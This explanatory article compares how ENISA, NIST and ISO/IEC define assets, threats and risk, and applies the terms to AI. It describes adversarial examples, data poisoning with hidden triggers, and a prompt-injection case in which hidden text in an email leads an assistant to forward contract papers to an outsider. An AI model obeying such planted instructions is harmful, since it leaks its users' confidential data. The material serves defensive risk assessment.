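# How ENISA, NIST and ISO/IEC define asset, threat, vulnerability, impact and risk, and how the terms apply to AI

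## Where the terms come from and how a risk assessment uses them

In a security risk assessment, an organisation works out what could go wrong with its information and computer systems, how likely that is, how much harm would follow, and what to do about it. Assessors describe their findings in a small set of terms. An asset is something of value that needs protection. A threat is a circumstance, event or cause that could lead to harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Impact is the harm that follows from an event, or the size of that harm, and likelihood is the chance that something happens. Assessors estimate risk, usually from likelihood and impact. A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as a filter, a permission limit or a review.

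These one-line meanings leave out a good deal of disagreement. Most of the definitions in use come from three sources: ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency; NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; and ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish security standards jointly. Their wordings differ, as do those of the laws that draw on them. For instance, the EU's NIS Directive of 2016 defined risk as a kind of circumstance or event. Eckmaier, Fumy and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Management Standards*, a report for ENISA, noted that this is closer to a threat than to what ISO means by risk. Kolouch, Továrňák and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity*, a law journal article, described engineers, security staff and lawyers who define the same concept in quite different ways.

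### The three bodies and the force of their documents

ENISA, which the EU set up in 2004, gives advice and does not make law. A notice at the front of the 2022 report presents the contents as ENISA's views and interpretations, for information only. Binding duties come from EU legislation, such as the NIS 2 Directive, which replaced the 2016 directive and which each member state has to write into its own law. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 requires ENISA to help establish European and international standards for risk management and encourage their use, which partly explains why ENISA uses so much ISO vocabulary.

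NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and writes its security guides for federal agencies. For private companies in the United States and elsewhere, following the guides is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

Experts from national standards organisations draft ISO and IEC standards in committees. The standards are voluntary, though Eckmaier and colleagues point out that a law can refer to a standard and even make compliance compulsory. The relevant standards belong to the ISO/IEC 27000 family. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27000:2026*, an introduction from the American member of ISO, explains what each standard covers. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and an organisation can be certified against it. ISO/IEC 27002 describes controls. ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on identifying, assessing and treating risks, so it contains most of the ISO definitions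 an assessor needs.

### Where each set of definitions comes from

The oldest ISO/IEC text discussed here is the 13335 series on managing the security of information technology. ISO has since withdrawn the series, and the first edition of ISO/IEC 27005 replaced part of it in 2008. ENISA's online glossary still uses some wording from a draft of ISO/IEC 13335-1, including in its definition of "asset".

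The second source of the terms is general risk management. ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary from 2009, and ISO 31000, a set of guidelines whose current edition dates from 2018, cover risk of every kind, from finance to project planning. When ISO and IEC revised ISO/IEC 27005 in October 2022, they aligned its terminology with ISO 31000. European standards bodies adopted the revision unchanged, and their edition (ISO, 2024) lists the source of most definitions. Risk, event, likelihood, consequence (ISO's term for the outcome of an event that affects objectives) and control all come from ISO 31000. "Risk scenario" comes from a standard for space projects. No outside source is listed for threat and vulnerability, the two terms most specific to security. ISO/IEC 27005 therefore uses them within a framework written for risk in general, in which outcomes can be good or bad.

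ISO/IEC 27000 used to provide the "terms and definitions commonly used in the ISMS family of standards" (ISO, 2018), where ISMS stands for information security management system. ISO (2026) replaced that fifth edition with a sixth in July 2026 and stated in the foreword that "it is no longer a terminology document". The new edition's clause on terms defines only the words that the overview itself needs.

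ISO/IEC 27005:2022 still refers readers to ISO/IEC 27000, without giving a year, for any term it does not define itself. Under ISO's rules, a reference without a year means the latest edition, which now contains very little vocabulary. Anyone who quotes a definition from ISO/IEC 27000 therefore needs to give the edition. The missing vocabulary matters less for "asset", since Kolouch and colleagues found no definition of the word in the 2018 edition either. ISO/IEC 27005:2022 has no entry for "asset" or "impact".

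NIST has its own guidance on risk. Special Publication (SP) 800-39, from 2011, divides risk management into four activities: framing, assessing, responding to and monitoring risk. SP 800-30 Revision 1, from 2012, covers assessment in detail. Eckmaier and colleagues compared SP 800-39 with the ISO texts and found that the ISO definitions were compact and very similar to each other, while definitions elsewhere were longer and clearly different. They found no definition of "risk acceptance" in the NIST guide.

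Kolouch and colleagues criticise NIST's definition of asset for leaving out data. However, their footnote cites the definition to a glossary from the Committee on National Security Systems, a different US government body.

### NIST's draft profile for AI, and the term "Super Intelligence"

None of these documents began as a text about AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's main attempt to connect its general security guidance with AI. The Cybersecurity Framework is a general catalogue of the security results that an organisation should aim for, and a profile sets priorities among them for one sector or technology. NIST released an initial preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Of the draft's three focus areas, only the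 first, securing the components of AI systems, concerns attacks on AI. The other two are using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

The profile is still a draft, so any wording from IR 8596 may change before the final version. NIST held a workshop on it in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the themes raised. Three online working sessions followed in April and May, and in November 2026 the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

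NIST now titles that page *Cyber SI Profile*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies need not alter regulations, contracts or historical documents that they have already issued.

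The order changed the name but kept the meaning, so SI covers whatever federal statute already defines as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter meets this definition. SI on a NIST page therefore does not mean "superintelligence" as the AI literature uses the word, for a system far more capable than any human.

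The definition may also change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can amend the statute. For now, both terms are in use. NIST uses "SI" in the running text of the project page, even for working sessions held months before the order, but the draft linked there still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

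### One assessment from start to finish

The terms are easiest to follow in an ordinary case without AI. For example, a firm keeps its payroll records on a server, which staff reach from home through a remote-access program. Before looking for risks, the firm sets the scope and criteria of the assessment, most importantly how much risk it will accept. The assessment then proceeds roughly as follows.

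1. **List the assets.** The payroll records come first, then the server and the program that give access to them. The firm might add the one bookkeeper who knows how the system works.
2. **Identify the threats.** A criminal could encrypt the records and demand a ransom, an employee could delete a folder by mistake, or a flood could reach the server room. ISO sorts the sources of risk into human, environmental and technical, and notes that a human source can be intentional or unintentional.
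3. **Find the vulnerabilities.** The remote-access program has a known flaw. Its supplier has published a fix, which the firm has not installed. The only backup sits on the same server as the original.
4. **Estimate impact and likelihood.** The firm works out what late wages, leaked bank details and a week of repairs would cost it. It judges how often criminals exploit this particular flaw, and takes into account the controls that it already has.
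5. **Rate the risk.** The firm combines the two estimates into a level and compares that level with the criteria it set at the start.
6. **Choose controls.** It installs the fix and moves a backup to another building.

In the last step, the firm could also avoid the risk by ending remote access, share it by buying insurance, or knowingly keep it. Any risk that remains afterwards is called residual risk, and the risk owner, the person with the authority to manage that risk, has to accept it. ISO warns that a control may not have the effect people assume and that treating one risk can create another. The second backup, for example, gives a thief one more copy to steal. The firm therefore repeats the process, with quick reviews of individual scenarios and a broader review at longer intervals or after a major change.

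The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 describes an event-based approach alongside the asset-based one. In the event-based approach, assessors begin with the events that could hurt the organisation and work back to how they might happen. Eckmaier and colleagues mention vulnerabilities and threat models as other starting points.

ISO and NIST also disagree about where a risk assessment ends. ISO's definition includes the comparison with the criteria in step 5. In NIST's SP 800-39, an assessment is meant to identify threats, vulnerabilities, harm and the likelihood of harm, and the comparison is not listed. Two organisations can therefore both report a finished risk assessment when only one has made the comparison.

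The payroll case is easy because its main vulnerability is a mistake in a program. An engineer can find the faulty lines, the supplier can rewrite them, and the firm can check whether it has the repaired version.

### Learned models and three attacks on them

In a conventional mail filter, a programmer writes the rules, such as one that blocks every message from a certain address. Much of modern AI instead uses learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to data. The procedure gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The resulting filter may be excellent, but no programmer wrote its rule for spam, and nobody can reliably work out that rule from the weights.

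A language model is a learned model for text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of a passage, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It may have many billions of weights.

Three attacks on learned models come up again and again in security work.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. If *f* is the model and *x* is a photograph it classifies correctly, the attacker leaves *f* unchanged and looks for a change *δ* to the photograph, too small for a person to notice, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is a wrong answer. With access to the model's weights, the attacker can calculate which tiny adjustment to each pixel moves the output most towards the error. An attacker who can't see the weights can send the model many variants and observe how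 its answers change.

Data poisoning happens earlier, before or during training. The attacker tampers with the training data to change how the resulting model behaves, and the effect is spread across the model's weights. Someone who can slip messages into a spam filter's training set might label a few hundred advertisements for one product as legitimate, and the filter may then let that product's advertisements through. A subtler version plants a trigger, so that the model behaves normally, including in tests, unless a particular phrase appears in the input.

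Prompt injection is an attack particular to language models, in which text placed in the model's input is followed as an instruction against the wishes of the operator or user. It works because the model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and any web page or document it is given as one stream of text. In a database query, a programmer can keep commands and data apart, and the database software enforces the separation. Developers of language models mark the different parts of the input and train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions, but this priority is a learned tendency that may hold in nearly every case and still sometimes fail.

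### The email assistant

The following example involves all of these difficulties. A company gives its staff an email assistant built on a language model, which the company rents from a supplier. Ordinary software fetches incoming mail, passes the text to the model, and carries out the actions that the model's output specifies. The assistant can read everything in an employee's mailbox and send mail in the employee's name without the employee's approval.

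An outsider emails one of the employees a routine question about an invoice. Below the question, the outsider has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find all correspondence about a pending contract and forward it to the outsider's address. The employee doesn't see this instruction. When she later asks the assistant to summarise her new mail, the software passes the model the text of every message, including the hidden text. If the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, it requests the forwarding, and the software sends the contract correspondence out of the company.

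Nobody has guessed a password or broken into a server. The software around the model has worked exactly as its programmers intended, and there may be no faulty code to find. An assessor recording the case has to fill in the same columns as for the payroll server, but almost every entry takes some thought. The assets could be the contract papers alone, or also the mailbox, the model and the company's reputation. The threat could be the outsider, the message or the act of forwarding. The vulnerability could be the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it was only meant to summarise, or the company's decision to let it send mail unsupervised.

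## What counts as an asset

An assessor starts by listing the assets because a threat or weakness matters only if it could harm one of them. ENISA, NIST and ISO/IEC now agree that an asset is something of value, but they differ on who it must be valuable to. Some older US definitions don't mention value and instead list kinds of systems and equipment.

### The definitions side by side

ENISA has published two relevant definitions. One is in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a catalogue of the assets in AI systems and the threats to them. The other is in *Interoperable EU Risk Management Toolbox* (2023), a set of common terms and scales that Papadatos, Rantos and colleagues wrote for the agency to compare risk assessments done by different methods. The ISO/IEC 27002 wording comes from SecAware's *What are "information assets"?* (2022), a post on a security consultancy's blog. NIST's *asset*,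 a page in its online glossary, reproduces nine definitions from different documents, and the table includes three of them.

| Document | What an asset is | Who values it |
|---|---|---|
| AI report by ENISA, 2020 | Anything that has value and therefore requires protection | An individual or organisation |
| Toolbox by Papadatos and colleagues, 2023 | Anything that has value and therefore requires protection | The organisation |
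| ISO/IEC 27002:2022 | Anything that has value | The organisation |
| CNSSI 4009, 2022 edition (glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems) | An item of value for achieving the mission or business objectives | The organisation |
| NIST SP 800-160, volume 2 | An item of value, tangible or intangible | Stakeholders |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 1.1 | Data, personnel, devices, systems and facilities that enable business purposes | The organisation |

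The ISO/IEC wording covers almost anything. SecAware points out that paperclips have value to an organisation and asks whether a security programme should therefore protect them. ENISA adds that an asset "therefore" requires protection, but this doesn't narrow the definition, because it makes the need for protection follow from the value. The assessor still has to decide which items are valuable enough to list.

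The definitions also differ on whose value counts, and this difference has larger effects. Suppose a company's mailboxes contain a medical letter from a customer, who values it highly, while the company may value it little. Under ENISA's 2020 wording, the letter is an asset because an individual values it. It is probably also an asset under SP 800-160 if the assessor treats the customer as a stakeholder. Under ISO/IEC 27002, it is an asset only if it has value to the company. An older cybersecurity standard, ISO/IEC 27032:2012, also counted value to an individual or a government, according to SecAware's *What is an 'information asset'?* (2019).

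The US definitions have changed. The 2015 edition of CNSSI 4009, as quoted in *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed major applications, support systems, personnel, equipment and a few similar items. It mentioned neither value nor data. The complaint by Kolouch and colleagues that NIST's definition omits data fits this wording. They had some reason to direct it at NIST, because Fraunhofer's *Asset*, a page that collects official definitions, traces the same list to NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* (2013). NIST withdrew that glossary in July 2019. The 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009 names information and data.

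The nine entries for "asset" in NIST's *Glossary* conflict. Software is a tangible asset in the 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009 but an intangible one in SP 800-160. A NIST report on blockchains defines assets as anything that can be transferred. NIST warns readers not to treat the entries as "official" or "preferred", so anyone quoting NIST on assets should name the document each definition comes from.

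ISO/IEC 27000:2012 defined an asset as "anything that has value to the organization". ISO and IEC later removed the entry, in the 2014 edition according to Fraunhofer. SecAware says the responsible committee could not agree on the meaning of "information asset" and, out of exhaustion, deleted that term and then "asset". The committee also shortened "information asset" in the other standards, usually to "asset", although SecAware thinks "information" would have been more accurate in most places. An assessor who wants a current ISO/IEC definition can quote ISO/IEC 27002:2022, since ISO/IEC 27005:2022 also lacks an entry for "asset".

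### Primary and supporting assets

A note to the definition in ISO/IEC 27002:2022 divides assets into primary and supporting assets. Primary assets are information and business processes or activities. Supporting assets are what these rely on, such as hardware, software, networks, staff and sites. In the payroll case, the records and the monthly payment of wages are primary assets, while the server, the remote-access program and the bookkeeper are supporting assets.

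France's national cybersecurity agency, in a definition that Fraunhofer reproduces, has assessors judge sensitivity only for primary assets and vulnerabilities only for supporting assets. The payroll server, for example, may be cheap to replace, but its missing update matters because an attacker could reach records through the server.

Papadatos and colleagues adopted the division, basing their categories on ISO/IEC 27005:2018 and on ITSRM2, the European Commission's own risk management method. Their primary assets are processes, functions and services on the one hand, and information and data on the other. They sort supporting assets into five groups:

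- hardware, including network equipment, which has no group of its own
- software and applications
- personnel
- locations and utilities
- organisational infrastructure, which includes policies, procedures and services such as cloud hosting

They describe supporting assets as the means of reaching primary assets, and their threat catalogue lists the supporting assets that each threat can affect. They measure an asset's value by the greatest harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause. Information is confidential if only authorised people can read it, has integrity if it is accurate and complete, and is available if authorised people can use it when they need it.

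### ENISA's six categories of AI asset

For AI, ENISA grouped assets by their part in building and running a system. The mail filter that learns to recognise spam has assets in all six categories:

- data, such as the labelled messages on which the developers train the filter
- model, such as the trained filter and its parameters
- actors, such as the data scientists, or an outside firm that provides a ready-trained model
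- processes, such as the labelling of messages as spam or legitimate
- environment and tools, such as the processors and software libraries used in training
- artefacts, such as an access control list, which is a table of who may read or change a file

ENISA also linked each asset to stages in the life of an AI system. Raw data, for instance, belongs to the data collection stage. An assessor can use these links to work out when an asset needs attention.

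The catalogue has some awkward entries. ENISA listed model parameters, training parameters, trained models and tuned models separately, although in a finished filter all four may be stored in one file of numbers. It also listed model performance, meaning accuracy and speed, which is a property of a model and probably belongs under the model's value. The actors listed as assets can also be attackers, as ENISA recognises in its list of threats. The catalogue dates from 2020, before language models came into wide business use, and has no entry for a prompt or an AI agent. ENISA expected the mapping of assets to take time to mature.

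### What the draft Cyber AI Profile asks organisations to inventory

In their draft for NIST, Megas and colleagues list prompts and agents among the components that an organisation should secure. Seven lines of the draft concern asset management. The draft proposes a priority for each line, from 1 (highest) to 3, separately for securing AI, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

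In the column on securing AI, the inventory of hardware has priority 3, and standard practice is enough. Three other lines have priority 1:

- **Data.** An organisation should record where a dataset came from, which use agreements or consents apply to it, and how the training process transformed it. An unexplained change could be a sign of data poisoning.
- **Network traffic.** The organisation should separate traffic from its staff, its ordinary automated processes, its AI tools and the outside world. It should also watch connections to the places from which it gets models and datasets.
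- **Life cycles.** It should check the quality of data for as long as a system uses them, so that errors do not spread into other systems.

The inventory of software, services and systems has priority 2, with a warning that AI features inside purchased products can be hard to spot. The most detailed list for this inventory covers models, programming interfaces, access keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions, but it appears only in the column on using AI for defence. In the column on securing AI, Megas and colleagues write that standard practice applies. That seems a weakness of the draft, since the list would suit an email assistant as well as a security tool.

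### Weights, prompts, training data and permissions

A machine-learning model's weights are both information and software in the toolbox's terms. They are numbers in a file, which a thief can copy, and they determine what a program does. Under the 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009, the weights are a tangible asset if an assessor classifies them as software and an intangible asset if the assessor classifies them as data.

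The label matters mainly because it affects which checks an assessor makes. An assessor who lists the weights as information will ask who can copy them but may forget to ask which version is running and what depends on it, while one who lists them as software may forget to ask who can copy them. The French rule doesn't work well here, because weights can be valuable in themselves and also have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. A practical solution is to give the weights one row and ask both sets of questions.

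A system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to a language model, is also an asset. This text works like a program's settings. Its integrity often matters more than its confidentiality, because a stranger who rewrites the email assistant's instructions changes its behaviour for the whole staff, while one who only reads them may learn little.

A training set held by a supplier can also be an asset of the customer, because the rented model's behaviour depends on it. The definitions in the table do not require ownership, and another entry on NIST's page covers resources that an organisation "possesses or employs". The customer can't guard data it has never seen, so listing the training set as an asset mostly gives it questions to ask the supplier. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to ensure before entering a contract that the supplier's training methods and input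 data are accessible and transparent. A small customer of a large AI company can rarely insist on this.

Permissions are harder to classify. ENISA's catalogue includes the access control list as a separate asset, which makes sense because anyone who alters the list can give themselves access. The draft profile's detailed list includes permissions in the record for a model or agent. An agent is an AI system that acts through other software, as the email assistant does when it sends a message. Recording permissions this way is usually more helpful for a risk assessment. The company wouldn't mind losing the permission "can send mail without approval", but that entry helps the assessor judge how much harm the assistant could do.

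### Who owns a rented model

IsecT's *Information asset checklist* (2022) quotes ISO/IEC 27002:2022 as recommending an inventory of "information and other associated assets, including owners". Papadatos and colleagues define an asset's owner as whoever is responsible for its production, development, maintenance, use and security, as appropriate, even without property rights in it. The owner of a rented model therefore need not be the supplier, as it would be in everyday speech. They add that the owner is often the best person to judge what the asset is worth to the organisation.

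A company that rents a model usually has its software send text to the model and receive the output through an application programming interface (API). The supplier develops and maintains the model, and the company decides how to use it. The company can therefore name its head of IT as the owner of the service and note beside the entry that the supplier controls the weights. In the toolbox, the rented model fits best under organisational infrastructure, next to cloud hosting. The supplier would probably list the same weights as a primary asset, since they are information that its business depends on.

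The company also sends text to the supplier through the API. Megas and colleagues recommend checking a supplier's terms of service to see who owns the data and how it may be used. If the terms let the supplier keep the text of employees' mail, that copy needs its own row in the asset inventory.

### People's rights as the "asset"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to match their security measures to the risk to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data they process. ENISA interpreted this to mean that the "asset" to protect is "the unconstrained exercise of individuals' rights", and not only the information. It was worried about firms that consider only their own economic losses and accept high risks because they assume an incident is unlikely.

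A right is hard to list in an inventory because it has no location or version, and nobody in the company owns it. But an assessor can note beside each dataset whose data it contains and what those people stand to lose. This may change which datasets the assessor focuses on. For example, an old folder of job applications is worth almost nothing to the company, but a leak could seriously hurt the applicants.

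People's rights can also be harmed without a data leak. If someone corrupts the data used by a system that decides on loans, the system may wrongly refuse people credit. The lending decision therefore belongs on the asset list as a process, with the applicants noted beside it. The toolbox partly supports this approach, since its definition of an asset mentions only value to the organisation, but its definition of asset value counts harm to data protection as well as to the business.

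### The assets of the email assistant

The company's list for the email assistant might look like this:

| Asset | Kind | Who is responsible | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract correspondence | Primary: information | Head of legal | Confidentiality |
| Other mail, including outsiders' personal data | Primary: information | Department heads | Confidentiality |
| Mail text kept by the supplier | Primary: information | Head of IT, through the contract | Confidentiality |
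| Reading and answering mail | Primary: process | Department heads | Availability |
| Rented language model | Supporting: outside service | Head of IT; the supplier controls the weights | Integrity |
| System prompt | Supporting: settings | Head of IT | Integrity |
| Software around the model, with permission to read and send mail | Supporting: software | Head of IT | Integrity |

The outsider in the example wanted only the contract correspondence. The model and the software around it are on the list because they gave the outsider a way to reach the correspondence.

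The table leaves out the company's reputation. CNSSI 4009 and SP 800-160 both name reputation as an intangible asset, so an assessor who follows either document could add a row for it. The toolbox has no category for reputation, and leaving it out avoids counting the same loss twice, since damage to reputation will come up later as a harm that follows from the leak.

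## What counts as a threat

After listing the assets, an assessor asks what could harm them. NIST and ENISA usually define a threat as a circumstance or event, whereas ISO and IEC define it as a potential cause of an incident. Some governments reserve the word for people who intend harm, and one NIST report treats a threat as a probability. The choice of definition affects whether some attacks on machine learning models count as threats and how an assessor classifies an AI agent that does damage nobody asked for.

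### The definitions side by side

The NIST wording in the table comes from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Revision 1, 2012). The other three definitions are in *Threat*, another page from CIPedia, Fraunhofer's collection of official definitions. CIPedia attributes the EU wording to the legislative file that became the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, where the term is "cyber threat".

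| Document | What a threat is | What it could harm | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-30 Revision 1 | Any circumstance or event | The organisation's operations and assets, individuals, other organisations or the nation | Through an information system, by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service |
| ENISA's online glossary | Any circumstance or event | An asset | By unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure, modification of data, or denial of service |
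| ISO/IEC 27000:2014 | A potential cause of an unwanted incident | A system or organisation | Not restricted |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | Any potential circumstance, event or action | Network and information systems, their users and other persons | Not restricted |

Denial of service means making a system unavailable to the people who need it.

A person can be a threat under the ISO/IEC wording, because a person can cause an incident. Under NIST's wording, a threat is a circumstance or event, so it has to be something the person might do. For the email assistant, an assessor who follows ISO/IEC could enter the outsider or the hidden instruction as the threat, with the forwarding of the contract papers as the incident. An assessor who follows NIST could enter the forwarding as the threat and record the outsider separately as the source. Both entries are correct, but merging the two assessments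 would put causes and events in the same column.

The list of means in the NIST and ENISA definitions is harder to apply to AI. Suppose a bank uses a learned model to read the amounts on scanned cheques, and a customer makes tiny changes to a cheque so that the model reads 100 euros as 700. The altered cheque is an adversarial example. The bank loses money, but none of the listed means clearly applies, because the customer is allowed to submit cheques, has altered only their own document, and has left the bank's system running normally. An assessor could call the wrong amount in the bank's records a modification of information, but that stretches the phrase. The ISO/IEC and EU definitions have no such list, so they cover the case easily.

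NIST SP 800-221 defines a threat more broadly, as any circumstance or event that could adversely affect the organisation's operations, by whatever means. This is the better definition to quote for an assessor who works with NIST documents and has machine-learning models to protect.

### Conflicting entries in NIST's glossary

NIST's online glossary page for *threat* lists 22 definitions. Sixteen begin with the same phrase about a circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact something, and differ mainly in whose operations they mention or which means they list. The other six include the ISO/IEC wording, which NIST used in NISTIR 8053.

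The entry from NISTIR 7435 differs most from the others because it defines a threat as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring". An assessor who took this literally and then estimated likelihood as a separate step would count likelihood twice. CIPedia quotes a European Commission glossary on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards that also defines a threat as a likelihood.

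Other entries merge the threat with different parts of the assessment. SP 800-160 includes both the cause of a loss and its consequences in one definition. NISTIR 8286 describes a threat as "a negative risk", and the NIST glossary entry for "negative risk" gives definitions of threat.

FIPS 200, a mandatory standard for US federal agencies, uses "threat" in the usual sense but also to mean the potential for a threat source to successfully exploit a particular vulnerability. After the payroll firm installs its missing update, the threat remains in the usual sense because criminals are still encrypting records for ransom, but in the second sense the threat that depended on the flaw fixed by the update is gone. Germany's information security agency avoids this ambiguity by using *Bedrohung* for the circumstance or event and *Gefährdung* for what arises when a *Bedrohung* meets a weakness.

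CIPedia also lists definitions that require intent. One Australian government glossary defines a threat as a source of harm that is deliberate or has intent to do harm, and a British definition begins with "intent and capacity". A flood that reaches the payroll server is not a threat under these definitions, but it is under those of NIST, ENISA, ISO/IEC and the EU.

### Threat sources and threat events

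NIST clears up some of the confusion over the word "threat" by separating threat sources from threat events. A threat source is the person, failure or natural cause that a threat comes from, and a threat event is what happens when that source acts or fails. If a criminal encrypts the payroll records, the criminal is the source and the encryption is the event.

The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, a compliance guide, summarises NIST's four kinds of source:

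- **Adversarial:** an individual, group, organisation or state that attacks deliberately.
- **Accidental:** a user who makes a mistake, with or without special privileges on the system.
- **Structural:** a failure of equipment, software or environmental controls such as air conditioning.
- **Environmental:** a natural disaster, or an outage of infrastructure that the organisation relies on.

The word "environmental" appears in the descriptions of both structural and environmental threat sources. ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline by a working group at the body that coordinates internet domain names, distinguishes the two by control, classing infrastructure failures outside the organisation's control as environmental. A broken cooling unit in the firm's own server room is therefore structural, while a regional power cut is environmental. If a software fault takes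 a supplier's rented model offline, the failure is structural for the supplier and probably closer to environmental for its customers.

Assessors describe an adversarial source by its capability, intent and targeting, which together indicate how dangerous the attacker is to the organisation. The outsider who emails the assistant needs little capability, intends to obtain the contract papers, and has chosen this company. A failed disk or an employee's mistake has no intent or target, so assessors estimate the range of effects. With natural disasters, the source and the event are almost the same thing, as the ICANN outline notes, and assessors can add severity and duration.

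Separating threat sources from threat events is useful for learned models because different sources can produce the same event. A spam filter may learn to let advertisements through because an attacker poisoned its training data or because an employee mislabelled the same messages by mistake. The damage to the weights may be identical, but checks on who can write to the training set would do more against the attacker, while having a second person review the labels would do more against the mistake.

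A spam filter can get worse over a year because spammers have changed their style, even though its weights haven't changed. ENISA calls this kind of slow change concept drift. It is a common problem with learned models, and it has no obvious source, since nobody has attacked this filter in particular or made a mistake, and nothing has broken. An assessor would probably classify the drift as structural, because the software no longer does its job.

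### ENISA's five steps

In its 2020 report on AI, ENISA described a method for finding threats in five steps. For the email assistant, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Identify the objectives.** The company decides which security properties it needs. Only authorised people should read the contract correspondence, for example.
2. **Survey the system.** It maps the mailbox, the model, the software around the model and the supplier's service, along with the connections between them.
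3. **Identify the assets.** It picks out the parts that need protection.
4. **Identify the threats.** For each asset, and for the assets as a group, it asks how they could fail in a way that defeats the objectives from step 1.
5. **Identify the vulnerabilities.** It works out, usually from known attacks, whether the system is open to the threats it has found. ENISA left most of this step to later work.

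The method starts from properties, so the choice of properties limits which threats it can find. ENISA started with confidentiality, integrity and availability, then added three other traditional properties: authenticity, authorisation and non-repudiation (people can't later deny what they did). It also added seven that matter particularly for AI: robustness, trustworthiness, safety, transparency, explainability, accountability and data protection.

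ENISA then tied all ten back to the original three. For example, safety may suffer when integrity or availability does, and accountability may suffer when integrity does. This keeps the method compatible with ordinary security assessments, but it requires a broad definition of integrity. ENISA counts biased input data as a breach of integrity, even if nobody tampered with it.

### Eight categories and 74 threats

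ENISA sorted the threats it found into eight categories from its general threat taxonomy. The last column of the table adds the closest of NIST's four kinds of threat source. ENISA did not make this comparison.

| ENISA's category | What it covers | Nearest NIST source |
|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity and abuse | Malicious acts intended to steal, alter or destroy a target | Adversarial |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or seizing someone else's communication | Adversarial |
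| Physical attacks | Destroying, stealing or getting unauthorised access to physical assets | Adversarial |
| Unintentional damage | Unintended actions that harm people or property, or make something less useful | Accidental |
| Failures and malfunctions | Hardware or software that works only partly or not at all | Structural |
| Outages | Unexpected disruption, or service below the required level | Structural or environmental |
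| Disasters | Sudden accidents and natural catastrophes | Environmental |
| Legal | Action by third parties to prohibit something or obtain compensation | None |

Legal action is harder to classify than the other threats. A publisher who sues over the use of its books as training data acts deliberately, but isn't attacking the system in the security sense. Still, if a court orders the supplier to withdraw the model, the company loses its email assistant, just as it would in a power cut. Legal action doesn't fit the SP 800-30 definition well, because the harm doesn't come through an information system. It does fit the EU definition, which covers any action that could disrupt a system.

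ENISA's threat categories mix sources of harm, such as "disasters", with events, such as "outages". The categories overlap because an attacker can cause an outage on purpose. ENISA listed some threats under more than one heading because they can be accidental or malicious.

ENISA's total of 74 threats includes repeats. It is also incomplete, because ENISA concentrated on threats specific to AI. It covered threats to the cloud services and networks that AI systems run on only briefly, and referred readers to its separate reports on them. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, but the list is still useful to an assessor who would otherwise think only of hackers.

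ENISA also lists who might do the harm: criminals, insiders, state-sponsored attackers, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, unskilled attackers who run other people's scripts, and business competitors. The insiders include employees who corrupt a dataset by accident. All of these are people or organisations. ENISA doesn't list AI as an actor, though it describes AI as a tool that some of them might use.

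### ISO/IEC 27090 and deliberate attacks

ISO and IEC published their own standard on threats to AI, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work. It is narrower in scope than ENISA's work. *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a review by the security consultancy IsecT, describes three main clauses. Clause 5 covers the application of information security, clause 6 covers ways someone might compromise an AI system, and clause 7 covers the countermeasures and how they interact. Annex A maps attacks to assets and life cycle stages. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

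The standard has about a page on each of at least a dozen threats, with a description, the possible consequences, and ways to detect and counter the attack. They include:

- poisoning of data or models
- evasion, the usual name for attacks with adversarial examples
- membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data
- model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model
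- theft of a model
- prompt injection

According to IsecT, the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely leaves out accidents, design flaws, power problems and insiders. It is written for the owner of an AI system, so it contains little about harm the system might do to users or third parties. IsecT also says that it excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems.

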